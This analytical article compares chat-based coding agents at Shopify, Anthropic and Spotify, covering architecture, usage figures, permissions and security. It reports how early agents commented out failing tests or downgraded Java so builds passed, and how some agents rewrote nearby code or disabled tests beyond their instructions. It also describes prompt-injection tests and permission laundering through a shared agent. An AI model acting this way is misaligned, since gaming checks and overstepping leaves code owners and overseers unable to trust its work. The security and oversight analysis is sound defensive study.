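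The single container was also a security problem. Code written by the model ran alongside the access tokens for other systems, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the agent to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault. When the agent calls one of those tools, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the token and makes the call. Aquifer has a credentials proxy too. Such a proxy prevents token theft, but a hijacked agent can still use it to do harm.

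Separation also made Anthropic's service faster, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%. At Shopify, where many sessions may be questions that need no code, the faster response could matter as much as safety.

The drawback is that file edits and commands have to cross a boundary between systems, which adds delay. For River the delay should be negligible. If each of the 50 tool calls in a 19-minute session took an extra tenth of a second, the session would last five seconds longer.

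Shopify warns other firms that they will not be able to add this separation later, but Anthropic did, after starting with a single container. Stripe manages with the agent loop on the same machine as the code. A minion's run is short and belongs to one engineer, who can start another if the machine dies. Losing a River thread would do more harm, because it may contain contributions from several people over a long period.

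### Conversations, events and batch jobs

Once River was running, other Shopify teams wanted agents for jobs such as migrations, compliance scans and performance investigations. Aquifer lets them add one by writing a profile that specifies a system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a set of skills and extensions, sandbox rules and a default model. River and an agent that reviews pull requests are two such profiles. The platform runs work in three modes.

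| Mode | Example | What starts it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | River | A person in Slack | The session log, so the conversation can resume |
| Automation | Pull request review | An event in another system | The session log, often with no person involved |
| Job | CI or batch work | A program that needs one task run | The output; keeping a log is optional |

A single repair might use all three modes. River, working in a Slack thread, changes the export button and opens a pull request. The pull request triggers the review agent, while CI runs the tests in a temporary sandbox that the platform then destroys. Shopify reports that whenever it tried a different architecture, it ended up reinventing one of these modes. Aquifer was still replacing River's earlier foundations at the time, so the design had not yet been tested much.

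InfoQ's *How Shopify Orchestrates AI-Powered Mobile App Development without Overloading Developers' Machines* (2026) reports that Shopify built Remote Dev, a specialised environment where agents build and test iPhone and Android apps in parallel on remote machines. Lütke had told Farnam Street that developers often ran 10 to 50 agents at once and were reaching their computers' memory limits.

### One repository for everything

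Shopify began preparing for agents in early 2024, well before it had River. Its code was spread over many repositories, each team had its own way of setting up a development environment, and engineers waited too long for test results. The company decided to move everything it ships into a single repository, World. It also adopted Nix, a tool that builds software from an exact description of all the components it needs. Engineers' machines, the CI system and the live servers could then use the same environment.

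Some employees considered the move a waste of effort, and it did break things. CI's workload grew about tenfold almost overnight. Engineers had to rebuild the test infrastructure because any change might now require recompiling much of the code. The cache of finished builds became a product in its own right, and teams had to undo dozens of local assumptions one at a time.

In return, an agent that starts at the top of World can follow a problem across the whole company's code, such as from an error in a live system's log to the change that caused it. For the French export, River could look at both the button and the shared code that formats amounts, even if different teams owned them. Shopify concludes, much as Gray did at Stripe, that everything it did for agents also helped its engineers. Spotify has also found that agents benefit from consistent code. Shopify has not measured how much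 of River's performance depends on World, and doing so would be hard now that the old repositories are gone.

A shared repository also means a shared queue for merging changes. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking a test, a batch of 20 passes 82% of the time and a batch of 60 only 55%. After a failure, engineers have to find the faulty change, remove it and test the rest again. Parakhin told Latent Space that this now caused more delay than waiting for review, and that Shopify saved time overall by letting an expensive model spend an hour checking a change beforehand. He had always opposed microservices, which split a system into small programs that teams can release separately, but now wondered whether they might make a comeback. They would ease the queue, but splitting the code into separate repositories as well would make it harder for an agent to read code from the whole system.

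### 59,918 sessions and 3,536 merged pull requests

Shopify reported 59,918 River sessions in 5,170 Slack channels over 30 days in spring 2026. It said the sessions "touched the work of" more than 7,000 people, which is close to the whole company, since Lütke put the number of people in Shopify's Slack at 7,000. That phrase may include people who never asked River for anything. The figures come from a table that River fills in about its own sessions.

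In the same period, Shopify merged 3,536 pull requests that River had coauthored, or about 825 a week. River coauthored one in eight of the company's merged pull requests. Shopify's count is lower than the 1,300 a week from Stripe's minions, even though coauthored pull requests can include human-written code, which Stripe's count excludes.

The merged pull requests amount to about 6% of the number of sessions. This is not a success rate, because many sessions were never meant to change code. Employees also ask River to answer questions about the company, query data, summarise a discussion, write a ticket, draw a diagram or build a prototype. Other sessions will have failed or ended in a pull request that nobody merged, and some pull requests may have taken several sessions. Shopify has not published a breakdown. If 20% of sessions aimed at a code change, River would have produced about 30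 merged pull requests for every 100 such sessions. If 60% did, it would have produced about 10. River's value to Shopify may lie mostly in its answers, but the company has not published how often they are correct.

The pull request figures from May also don't fit together. Lütke wrote that River had opened 1,870 pull requests in the main repository in one week. If 77% were merged, that would be about 1,440 a week, or 6,170 in 30 days. The engineering article later that month reported 3,536 for the whole company, 43% fewer, and did not explain the difference. Precise calculations based on the 77% are therefore risky.

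By September, Lütke's estimate had risen to "probably up to about 50%" of pull requests starting in the company chat. This was a spoken guess, and it covered pull requests created, while the one-in-eight figure covered those merged. Even so, it suggests that chat had gone from a minor to a major source of code changes at Shopify within months.

### Work that doesn't belong in a public channel

Shopify calls the privacy of an agent thread "a disadvantage", but some work requires it. A company can't discuss an unfixed security hole, a planned acquisition or a complaint about a manager in front of 7,000 people. Ordinary support work can be sensitive too. The most useful evidence about the French export is the customer's own file, which contains their buyers' names and orders.

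Because River has access to the data warehouse, an employee who is allowed to see restricted sales figures could ask for them in a public channel, and everyone in the company could then read the answer. A second person who joins the thread could ask for more. Shopify's article doesn't explain whose permissions apply in either case.

People may also hesitate to ask. Lütke admits that asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question. Those with the most to learn may be the most reluctant, because a basic question can embarrass them. River's wide use suggests that most employees overcame this reluctance at least some of the time, but usage figures don't include questions they took elsewhere. Parakhin said employees could use any AI tool they liked, with effectively unlimited use at the company's expense.

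Lütke also uses a more private agent, an AI "chief of staff" that he described in the Farnam Street interview. It has access to personal notes and many company systems, and for important decisions it assembles a small council of agents with different expertise. Privacy is sensible for a chief executive, but lawyers, recruiters and security engineers have similar reasons to want it.

The transcripts therefore overrepresent work that people are comfortable showing to colleagues, and River's skills will improve most for that kind of work. A company could let the agent work in some private channels, with separate permissions in each, as Anthropic does. But it would then have to keep lessons from those channels out of the shared skill files, because an instruction for handling a planned acquisition, for example, would reveal the plan.

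## Anthropic: one shared agent per channel, with its own accounts

Anthropic's agent, Claude Tag, works in private Slack channels as well as public ones, and each private channel can have its own permissions and memory. It went on sale on 23 June 2026, when Anthropic's staff were already using an internal version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls tagging Claude one of the main ways staff get things done. In December it was still in public beta for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans.

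Claude Tag has its own accounts, whereas Claude Code in Slack, the product from the nine-stage example, works under the account of the person who asks.

### One identity, many threads

Every member of a channel talks to the same Claude. If the support employee tags it about the French export button, Claude opens a session in a thread under the message, builds a sandbox for that thread and posts a checklist that it edits as it works. Anthropic warns that a thread can look frozen while Claude is still working, because Slack sends no notification when a message is edited. The sandbox disappears a few minutes after Claude finishes, but the transcript stays, and a later reply resumes the session in a new sandbox, much as in Shopify's Aquifer.

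Two threads in the same channel are separate sessions that can run at the same time. They share the channel's permissions and notes, so "one agent per channel" means one identity and one memory per channel.

As with River, anyone in the channel can steer a task by replying in its thread. But if the colleague who guessed at accents deletes that reply, Claude gets no notice and keeps the version it has already read, so somebody has to correct it in a new reply. When people tag Claude late in a long thread, it receives only some of the messages, which may not include the one that explains the problem.

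Claude keeps notes for each channel. It can also save workspace notes from a public channel, and it reads these in every channel. It can't add to the workspace notes from a private channel, so it doesn't carry what it learns there into other channels.

### Work that Claude starts

Anyone in a channel can ask Claude for a routine, a task that runs on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a change in a repository. For example, the support team could have Claude go through the failed exports every Monday. According to Anthropic, routines run with the channel's access, not that of the person who set them up.

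Claude may also join a conversation without a mention if it judges that a reply would help. With "ambient" behaviour switched on, it passes on information it thinks people need and follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet. But Claude stops reading a channel's general messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted. Stripe is more cautious and requires somebody to press a button even for flaky-test tickets. Anthropic has not published how often the unprompted messages are useful.

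### What the 65% counts

According to Anthropic's announcement, the internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of the product team's code. That figure covers one team at an AI company, while River coauthored one in eight merged pull requests across all of Shopify.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted lines of code, changes or something else. Suppose a team merges 70 changes written by people, with 30 lines each, and 30 written by the agent, with 130 lines each. The agent has written 65% of the lines but 30% of the changes.

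The figure may refer to approving code rather than writing it. Cat Wu, who leads product work on Claude Code, gave the same percentage to *Fortune*, and *Anthropic launches Claude Tag* (Nolan, 2026) reported it as the share of the team's code changes that Claude Tag approves and incorporates. If that wording is exact, the agent has taken over the review of about two thirds of the team's changes, which would be a much bigger step than writing them. But the wording may be a loose paraphrase, because the announcement on the same day clearly referred to creating code.

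On either reading, the 65% figure doesn't measure how much people steered the work, how many attempts failed, or how often the code needed repair afterwards. The other 35% isn't necessarily handwritten, since Anthropic's engineers also have Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Tag and published the figure as part of its launch. Nolan notes that the company was trying to win business customers ahead of a likely stock-market listing.

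### Checking work that has no tests

Much of the work Anthropic's staff give Claude Tag isn't coding, so no automatic test can catch a bad result. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes several such jobs in detail, including the corrections people made. Anthropic chose these successes for a marketing article and cautions that the reported times reflect individual experiences.

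In a Slack thread of more than 15 messages, a sales representative wanted a plain-language handout about a new feature, and colleagues disagreed about what was needed. Hema Thanki, who works in product marketing, asked Claude to read the thread and write a one-pager. Claude produced a two-page draft in about two minutes.

Thanki then asked whether everything in it was correct. Claude separated the claims it had verified in public documentation from those that were its own framing, which it marked for the product lead to approve. Thanki supplied two official sources, and Claude rewrote a section to match their wording. She then noticed that Claude had worked from a truncated thread, which had skewed the framing, and pasted in the fuller discussion. The fourth version went to the product lead about 45 minutes after the first request.

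The first draft took two minutes, and checking and revising took most of the other 43, not counting the product lead's review. Claude's fact-check was useful, but a document with no false statements can still answer the wrong request. Claude couldn't discover the missing messages by comparing its draft with public documentation, so somebody who knew there was more to the discussion had to notice the gap.

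Steph Soderborg, who works in product strategy and operations, gave Claude the larger job of finding every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. Claude read the incident, escalation, support and feedback channels. After roughly 50 minutes it posted 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones, each with a link to its source. It had condensed these from about 120 raw findings. When Soderborg asked it to check its work, it found 15 more.

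If all 15 were genuine, the first report missed at least 29% of the issues (15 of 52), and a third pass might have found more. Readers can use the links to check whether a listed issue is real, but not to find issues that Claude missed.

Comparing two separate searches is one way to estimate how many issues a search misses. Say the first finds 37 issues, the second finds 40, and 30 appear in both. The first search found 30 of the second's 40, or 75%. If its 37 issues are also about 75% of all issues, there are about 49 in total. Two runs of the same model probably miss some of the same issues, so the real total would be higher. A manual search of a few channels would be a better comparison.

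Soderborg estimated that the report would have taken her at least a week or never been written. In that case, an incomplete list can be well worth having, as long as nobody treats it as complete.

Claude can also miss information because of its permissions. Soderborg also asked it to find every sales representative who had requested an upcoming feature for a customer. Claude tried about 20 versions of the search and listed roughly 24 accounts in 26 minutes. But it couldn't open the company's product-feedback hub, so it relied on Slack messages that referred to requests there. Any request that nobody had mentioned in Slack would be missing from the list.

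The legal team's channel handles the highest-stakes work. Molly Villagra, a product lawyer with no engineering background, set it up so that Claude reads every marketing document first. Claude flags problems such as unsupported claims, works with the marketer to fix them, and tags a lawyer about anything that still needs one. Turnaround fell from a day or more to 30 minutes per document.

Claude flagged three points in one newsletter, then settled one itself a few minutes later using internal documents. Villagra told it to try to verify its own flags in future, and Claude added this to its instructions. Every Friday it reviews the lawyers' feedback and proposes an update to those instructions, which Villagra has to approve.

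A rule like Villagra's saves the lawyers time, but they see less. Todorova doesn't explain whether a lawyer still reads a document in which Claude found nothing wrong. If nobody does, a misleading claim that Claude overlooks reaches the public after what looked like a quick, clean review. To guard against this, the lawyers could read a random sample of the documents that passed. If they read 100 and found no problems, they could be fairly confident that Claude had missed problems in fewer than about 3% of the documents that passed.

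Anthropic's customer guide, *Good habits for working with Claude Tag*, lets Claude declare a task finished if an objective check has passed and Claude can see the result. Otherwise, a person approves a draft or chooses between options. Anthropic recommends turning requests with no verifiable ending, such as "look at this", into questions. It also advises people to ask for proof, such as test output or a source link, so that they don't have to read the transcript.

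This is sensible, but a lot depends on how the check is worded. "Done when CI is green" could let Claude close the French export task with a useless fix for accented names, which "Done when a French export shows 12,50 in one column" would not allow. In Anthropic's example, somebody asks Claude to look after a pull request until it merges, and Claude may merge it as soon as the approvals arrive, before anyone has dealt with the reviewers' comments.

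### How a request gets its permissions

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why Claude acts under its own accounts in a channel instead of borrowing the requester's permissions. First, agents now schedule tasks and respond to events long after the requester has logged off. Second, when three engineers and a product manager debug something together, no one person's permissions are right all of the time.

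Suppose the support employee asks for a chart of last week's failed French exports. The request gets its permissions like this:

1. Beforehand, an administrator creates an account for Claude in the data warehouse and saves its credential (the key that proves who is calling) in Anthropic's credential store.
2. The administrator attaches that access to one channel, to a whole Slack workspace or to all of Slack. A channel inherits whatever the wider levels have.
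3. The employee tags Claude, which starts work in a sandbox that contains none of these credentials.
4. Claude's query leaves the sandbox through a gateway called Agent Proxy, which compares the destination with the administrator's rules. If nothing allows the destination, the proxy blocks the query.
5. If a rule matches, the proxy attaches the credential. Anthropic doesn't give the key to the model or the sandbox at any point.
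6. The warehouse records a query from Claude's account, and Claude posts the chart in the thread.

GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy. As at Shopify, this protects the keys but doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its access.

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude switches to the sender's account and can reach only what that person has connected. Anthropic recommends this for personal tasks and for data that people would rather open under their own name.

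Work in channels is charged to a balance that the organisation funds, and administrators can cap spending for the whole organisation and for each channel. The caps matter because, according to Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag*, anyone in the Slack workspace can tag Claude by default, even without a paid Claude seat.

Slack's own GitHub app takes the other approach. Security vendor Tenable's analysis, *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), notes that the app acts as whoever typed the command and sees only what that person can see. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* contrasts Claude Tag with Claude Code in Slack in the same way.

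| | Claude Tag in a channel | An agent that borrows the requester's rights |
|---|---|---|
| What it can open | Whatever an administrator attached to the channel | Whatever the requester can open |
| The same request from two colleagues | The same access | Possibly different access |
| Name in the connected system's records | Claude's account | The requester |
| How to cut off access | Revoke Claude's account once | Change each user's access |

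### When the agent can open more than the requester

Suppose an administrator attaches a repository to the support channel so that Claude can repair exports, and the repository also contains the company's fraud rules. A support employee who has no access to the repository asks Claude which payments the company checks by hand. Claude reads the code and answers in the thread. Claude has stayed within its permissions, but it has shown her and everyone else in the channel information that the repository's access list should have kept from her.

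Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Borah (2026), who works for the security vendor Akto, calls it "authorization laundering" in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* and gives the example of a product manager who gets Claude to reverse a deployment that the manager could not reverse alone.

Anthropic doesn't dispute that this can happen. In its June article on agent identity, it used the repository case as an example, called the arrangement unusual, and defended it as a necessary step for agents that work for whole teams. When Tenable reported the access model through Anthropic's channel for security flaws, Anthropic replied the same day, explaining the design.

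Claude uses no personal credentials, so a shared channel can't expose anyone's private documents, and an administrator can revoke Claude's access everywhere at once. Anthropic also lists predictability as an advantage, because what Claude can do doesn't depend on who asks. This is convenient for the administrator, but the critics object to it.

Administrators can limit the problem with existing settings. They can keep sensitive repositories out of public channels, which in most workspaces anyone can join, and restrict a private channel to what its least-privileged member may see. They can also create a separate account for Claude in each service. Anthropic warns against connecting an administrator's personal login, because every member of the channel could then use everything that login gives access to.

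By default, Claude doesn't work in channels that include guests from outside the company. Enterprise customers can also limit which roles may use Claude, but this affects only people with a custom role, because Anthropic says the standard roles always grant access. Roles don't determine what Claude may open for someone who is allowed to use it.

Anthropic's advice about the least-privileged member conflicts with its recommendation that teams grant generous access from the start. Suppose each employee can open a random 90% of the company's systems. If Claude may use only the systems that everyone in a channel can open, it can use about 35% of them in a channel of ten and 1.5% in a channel of 40. In practice, colleagues' permissions overlap much more, so the loss would be smaller. But teams with a large mixed channel still have to choose between an agent with limited access and one that lets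 some members reach systems they can't open themselves.

In June, Anthropic announced a check that would avoid this choice by letting Claude act only if both the channel's permissions and the requester's allow it. Borah noted in August that the check was not yet available. In December, Anthropic still told users in its documentation that Claude in a channel can summarise a document for somebody who can't open it.

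By then Anthropic had also added a way for Claude to ask for permission to use the requester's own calendar or email in the channel when a task needs it. Claude then works with that person's rights, only on that person's requests, and the requester can review the result before it appears in the thread. This feature adds the requester's rights to the channel's, whereas the announced check would restrict Claude to the rights that the requester and the channel share.

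Even that check would leave two gaps. It would cover only the rights of the person who asks, although everyone in the channel can read the answer. And a routine that runs at night has no requester to check. The company could use the rights of the person who set it up, but that person may have left.

### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is harder to recognise in a shared channel than in a private chat because any member may steer Claude, so an instruction from someone other than the requester is often legitimate. The danger comes from text written by outsiders, such as a customer's bug report, a comment on a pull request or a web page. If the French customer's report contained an instruction to post other customers' records, and Claude obeyed, an outsider would be using the channel's access.

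The security vendor Pluto Security tested Claude Tag in July 2026 by planting mock attacks in Slack messages, bug reports and project files. None of them worked, partly because the software labels channel messages as data before the model reads them. When Pluto asked Claude to contact a website that no administrator had approved, the proxy blocked the connection. Claude also refused to reveal a private channel's contents when asked from outside that channel, even by one of its members.

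These are good results, but Pluto stresses that its attacks were not exhaustive and that the refusals depend on the model's judgement, which can vary. If Claude refused 99.9% of attacks, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The customer therefore has to limit what a hijacked agent could do, as Bullen argued at Stripe.

Security vendors disagreed about whether automated messages could trigger Claude. Pluto found that Claude ignored posts from bots. In the same month, CPO Magazine's *Tego AI Finds Claude Tag Slack Integration Can Trigger Unauthorized Enterprise Actions* (2026), a press release from Tego, another vendor, reported that an automated post containing the text "@Claude" could trigger the agent. Anthropic's December documentation supports Tego's finding that Claude can reply to such a post, and adds that this can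 happen even if the company lets only signed-in staff use Claude. A firm that automatically posts customer feedback to a channel should therefore assume that a customer may be able to tag its agent.

### Shared notes and incomplete logs

Some of Pluto's other findings matter even without an attacker. A fact that one person saved in a public channel reached a different person in another channel, and Claude later brought it up in answer to a question that hadn't mentioned it. A wrong note could therefore mislead other teams until somebody corrected it.

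Pluto also set up a daily routine with one sentence and without anyone else's approval. Such a routine continues after its creator leaves the company, but stops if somebody removes the creator from the channel.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised administrators a log of everything Claude has done, with the name of whoever requested each task. Pluto found that the downloadable network log includes the Slack user and thread but leaves out GitHub actions and tool calls made through MCP. When Claude filed a bug report on GitHub during the test, no entry appeared in the log. GitHub's records show only that Claude's account acted. An investigator can follow a pull request's link back to the Slack thread to see who asked for it. The administrators' list of routines showed each one's schedule and prompt but not its creator, so an investigator would have to find the thread where somebody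 first requested the routine.

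## Spotify: adding chat requests to an automated maintenance system

Spotify was changing thousands of its programs automatically years before it had a coding agent. It built the agent, Honk, for edits that its scripts couldn't handle, and engineers later began calling it from Slack. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026), a summary of a talk that chief architect Niklas Gustavsson gave in May, reports that the older system had by then merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests, the vast majority without a person involved.

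### One script, thousands of repositories

Spotify runs on thousands of components, mostly small server programs and data pipelines (programs that process data in batches), owned by many teams. When a shared library changed, its owners used to ask those teams to update their code. Spotify said in 2023 that a new release of its framework for server programs used to take about 200 days to reach 70% of those programs. In 2021 the company began to make a library's owners responsible for updating all the code that used it. It gave them a set of tools called Fleet Management.

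The owners write a script that edits code and hand it to a tool called Fleetshift, which copies each repository, runs the script on it and opens a pull request with the changes. The owners can first run every affected repository's tests, so they see failures before other teams do. The time required fell from 200 days to less than seven.

Teams did not want to review all these pull requests, so Spotify built a program that merges them. The author of a change decides whether it should merge automatically, unless the code's owner has opted out. In 2023, owners had opted out only about 50 of the thousands of repositories. The program merges a change only if all tests pass and only during the owning team's working hours. Critical repositories have extra checks.

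After a merge, another program checks whether each component's next deployment or pipeline run fails, and alerts the author if too many do. For riskier changes, Fleetshift starts with the less important repositories and continues only when enough of them have run successfully. These checks can still miss a change that corrupts a pipeline's data without crashing it, because the run would probably count as a success.

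In 2022, Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 pull requests. The program merged 77% of them and people merged another 11%.

Automatic merging suits scripts because the same code makes the change in every repository. If a script has worked correctly in twenty repositories, there is good reason to trust it in the next one. Twenty good results from an agent are weaker evidence that the next will be good, because the agent may write a different change each time.

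### Where the scripts failed

Scripts worked well for simple edits, such as raising a version number in a build file, but poorly when the right edit depended on how each team had written its code. Suppose a library's owners swap the order of a method's two inputs. Most programs call the method directly, but some wrap it in their own function and others pass it to another method. The script needs a rule for each case, and in thousands of components nearly every case turns up. According to Spotify's November 2025 article *1,500+ PRs Later*, even the script that updated Java libraries had grown to over 20,000 lines. Few teams had the time or expertise to write scripts for more complex changes.

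Two Spotify engineers, Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic, described the result at a conference in March 2026. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that scripts could migrate 70% of the components in under a week, but that the remaining 30% were extremely difficult. Unfinished migrations also made the code more varied, which made the next script harder to write.

### Honk takes over the edit

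In February 2025, Spotify began testing whether an agent could replace the script. An engineer would describe the change in a prompt, and Fleetshift would still choose the repositories, open the pull requests and manage the merging.

Spotify first tried open-source agents, including goose, which Stripe later adapted. A November 2025 instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how they could not reliably produce changes fit to merge across thousands of repositories. Spotify then wrote its own agent loop. The user listed the relevant files, and the agent had ten turns per session and up to three retries to get the tests to pass. It could handle a one-line change, but when it had to alter a method and every place that called it, it often ran out of turns or forgot the task as its context window filled up.

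Switching to Anthropic's Claude Code solved much of this. By November 2025, Spotify had used it for about 50 migrations, and teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agents' pull requests. Spotify said these migrations took 60 to 90% less time than writing the code by hand. That comparison does not show how much time went into writing prompts and reviewing results.

At this stage, Honk could only run the checks, use a restricted version of Git, the version-control program, and run a short list of other commands. It could not search code elsewhere in the company or read internal documentation. Spotify wanted the prompt to contain everything the agent needed, because engineers can store a fixed prompt, test it and compare versions. Shopify made nearly the opposite choice with River, which looks things up as it goes. Spotify's choice makes sense for a migration, since one prompt may run in a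 thousand repositories and an hour spent improving it helps in all of them.

When a prompt was reused, Honk would attempt the change even in repositories that couldn't take it, perhaps because they used an older version of the language. Spotify learned to write down when the agent should do nothing. It also found that Claude Code did better with a description of the finished state than with step-by-step orders. But the company admitted that it was "flying mostly by intuition", with no structured way to compare prompts or models.

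The Slack connection came out of a hack week, when employees build whatever they like. Developers wanted to start a change from the thread where they were already discussing it, with the logs and tickets at hand. In the version Spotify described in November, the employee first talks to a separate agent that gathers information and writes the prompt, and Honk receives only that prompt. Product managers could use the Slack connection to propose simple changes without setting up a programming environment. By spring, using Honk from Slack had become routine. In Spotify's *Let's Talk Agentic Development*, a conversation with Anthropic staff, Gustavsson called it "very typical" for people to discuss a problem in Slack and then mention Honk to solve it. In May, Spotify released an early version of Honk v2, which lets several people work with the agent in a shared session.

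### Three ways to fail

When nobody supervises the agent, some failures cost much more than others. A December 2025 instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks three:

| Failure | What happens next | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Honk produces no pull request | Somebody may have to make the change by hand | A minor annoyance |
| The pull request fails CI | An engineer has to decide whether to repair half-broken code | Frustrating, and costly in time |
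| The pull request passes CI but is wrong | Reviewers may miss it among thousands of others, and it can break the live service | The most serious |

An agent can also turn the second failure into the third. Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said that early agents sometimes commented out a failing test, or downgraded the Java version, to make a build pass. When the test is commented out, CI passes with the fault still in the code, and the component's owners miss the warning that the failing test would have given them.

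### The checking loop

Spotify guards against the second failure with verifiers, programs that check the agent's code while the agent is working. Suppose Honk is repairing the French export button. It calls a single tool named "verify" but isn't given any details of what the tool will do. The tool finds a file in the repository that marks it as a Java project built with the program Maven, so it runs the Maven verifier. Other kinds of project trigger other verifiers. Together, the verifiers check the code's formatting, build the program and run its tests.

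A test run can produce thousands of lines of output, which would crowd the task out of the agent's context window. Many verifiers therefore return only the relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything passed. Honk reads the errors, changes the code and calls "verify" again.

The agent can't skip this step, because the harness runs every relevant verifier again when Claude Code is about to finish. If one fails, the harness shows the user an error message instead of opening a pull request, which turns the second kind of failure into the less harmful first kind. Stripe, by contrast, hands a branch back to the engineer even after it has failed CI twice. Both rules are reasonable, because Stripe's engineer asked for the change and may want the partial work, whereas a team that receives a migration from Fleetshift usually didn't ask for it.

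The verifiers couldn't detect when an agent did more than it was told. Some agents rewrote nearby code or disabled flaky tests, and the build still passed. Spotify therefore added a judge, a second language model that ran after all the verifiers. It compared the proposed change with the original prompt to decide whether the change stayed within the request.

Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected its course in half of those. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

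These numbers don't show how accurate the judge was, because Spotify had not yet tested it against changes that people had assessed. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 changes went too far. The judge would produce 250 vetoes if it caught 180 of them and wrongly vetoed 70 good changes, but also if it caught only 100 and wrongly vetoed 150. By March 2026, Spotify had concluded that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. As models improved, it removed the judge and relied on verification steps written into the prompts. Spotify has published no comparison of results with and without the judge.

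Even a more accurate judge would have passed a change that faithfully carried out a mistaken prompt, because the judge's task was to compare the change with the prompt.

Spotify also moved the verifiers to its normal CI. At first they ran only on Linux machines with one type of processor, which ruled out iPhone apps, and some builds lacked passwords or software they needed. By March, Honk was sending its branch to a service that ran the builds in CI, and it opened a pull request only after they passed. In May, Gustavsson said these builds could run on several operating systems.

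### A migration of 1,800 data pipelines

An April 2026 instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a project to retire two of the company's most heavily used datasets about users and replace them with new versions. About 1,800 data pipelines read the old datasets directly, and several thousand more depended on them indirectly. The team had six months and estimated that the work would take around 10 engineering weeks by hand.

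Backstage, Spotify's internal software catalogue, listed the pipelines that used each dataset. A code search then found the repositories to change. The pipelines used three frameworks. BigQuery Runner and dbt are based on the database language SQL, and teams across the company use them in much the same way. Scio, the third, gives programmers more freedom, and teams had used it in very different ways.

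The team never got the automated migration to work for Scio pipelines and dropped them from it. A prompt that covered every team's style became unwieldy, and Honk could not yet load extra instructions or look up a dataset's structure on its own.

For the other two frameworks, the team first had Claude rewrite a migration guide meant for human engineers. The guide left gaps, and Honk often guessed wrongly which new field should replace an old one. Such mistakes are dangerous because a query with the wrong field may still run and return wrong numbers. The results improved once the team gave Honk tables that matched every old field to its replacement. When the right replacement depended on what the pipeline was for, Honk left the field unchanged and added a comment with a link to the guide, so that the pipeline's owners could decide.

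The SQL repositories also had hardly any automated tests, so Honk could not check its own work there. The owners had to test each change by hand before merging it.

Fleetshift sent out 240 automated pull requests. Spotify doesn't say how many of the 1,800 pipelines they covered. One pull request can change several pipelines, but to cover all 1,800, each would have had to change an average of 7.5. The pull requests did not cover the Scio pipelines.

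Spotify reports a saving of 10 engineering weeks, which is also its estimate for doing the entire job by hand. If that estimate was right, the true saving must be smaller, because people still had to handle Scio, decide the difficult fields, write the tables and test the results. If each pull request took half an hour to test, testing alone would have taken 120 hours, or three working weeks. But the estimate looks low, because ten 40-hour weeks spread over 1,800 pipelines allows only 13 minutes to find, change and test each one by hand.

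### Consistent code and the software catalogue

Long before Spotify had agents, it had a rule that using fewer technologies makes its engineers faster. Gustavsson now argues that the same applies to agents. He said Claude does measurably worse in Spotify's more fragmented code than where the surrounding code is consistent.

He gave no figures, and fragmented code may also be older or less well tested, which would hurt an agent too. The dataset migration offers slight evidence that consistency matters more than tests for getting a usable change at all. Honk could migrate the SQL repositories, which generally lacked tests, but not the Scio pipelines, which generally had them. Tests in the SQL repositories would have spared their owners the manual checking.

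Spotify gives agents two kinds of help with this. The first is Backstage, which replaced roughly a hundred separate internal tools and records who owns each component. Agents can use it through MCP or typed commands. For the export button, Claude could look up which team owns the code that formats amounts, read that team's documentation and ask the team a question in Slack. This is a change from November 2025, when Honk had no documentation tools.

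The second kind of help is a set of coding standards. For each type of component, Spotify defines a "golden state", the technologies and practices it recommends. Teams can see in Backstage how fully their components meet it, and linters enforce part of it. In Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, a transcript of the May talk, Gustavsson describes code that calls another program in a way poorly suited to Spotify's systems. The linter reports the problem and Claude corrects it, which Gustavsson says happens all the time. A linter can only enforce rules that somebody has written down, but it enforces them in the same way for every agent and engineer.

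Kelly-Fenton and Mitic expect the benefits to build on each other. Honk can finish old migrations that scripts left 70% complete. This makes the code more uniform, which makes Honk's next changes easier to write and review.

### Maintenance or new features?

Spotify's executives have made larger claims for Honk than its engineers have. Gustav Söderström, the co-chief executive, said on an earnings call that an engineer on the way to work could use Slack to ask for a bug fix or a new feature in the iPhone app, receive the new version on their phone and merge it before reaching the office. Spotify quotes this claim on a page promoting Honk. The summary of Kelly-Fenton and Mitic's 2026 QCon London talk, *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, begins "We don't need LLMs to write new code" and argues that companies need them to clean up the code they already have.

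Tech Trenches' *Honk Is Not Magic* (2026), a critical essay from May, agrees with the engineers. It argues that Honk's documented successes are migrations and library updates that depend on 15 years of work on the catalogue, the standards and Fleet Management, and that a company without these would get much less from the same agent. The essay also criticises Spotify for not defining "using AI" or an "AI-assisted" contribution, and for publishing no figures for defects or reversed changes.

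Most of this criticism holds up. Spotify's best evidence is for maintenance, such as a Java migration across its server programs that took three days, when such upgrades used to take months. For new features, it offers Söderström's example and accounts of employees, including the chief executive, building prototypes in minutes, but prototypes don't have to work reliably for millions of listeners. One of the essay's objections is out of date, though. It contrasted Söderström's iPhone example with the December article, in which Honk could not yet check iPhone code, but Spotify had since been removing that limit.

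Honk's output grew quickly. In March 2026 it produced 1,000 merged pull requests every 10 days. Half a year earlier, the same number had taken three months. The March rate is about 700 a week, compared with Stripe's 1,300. Spotify doesn't separate Slack requests from migrations, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work comes from chat. It is also small compared with the thousands of automated maintenance changes that Gustavsson says Spotify ships every day.

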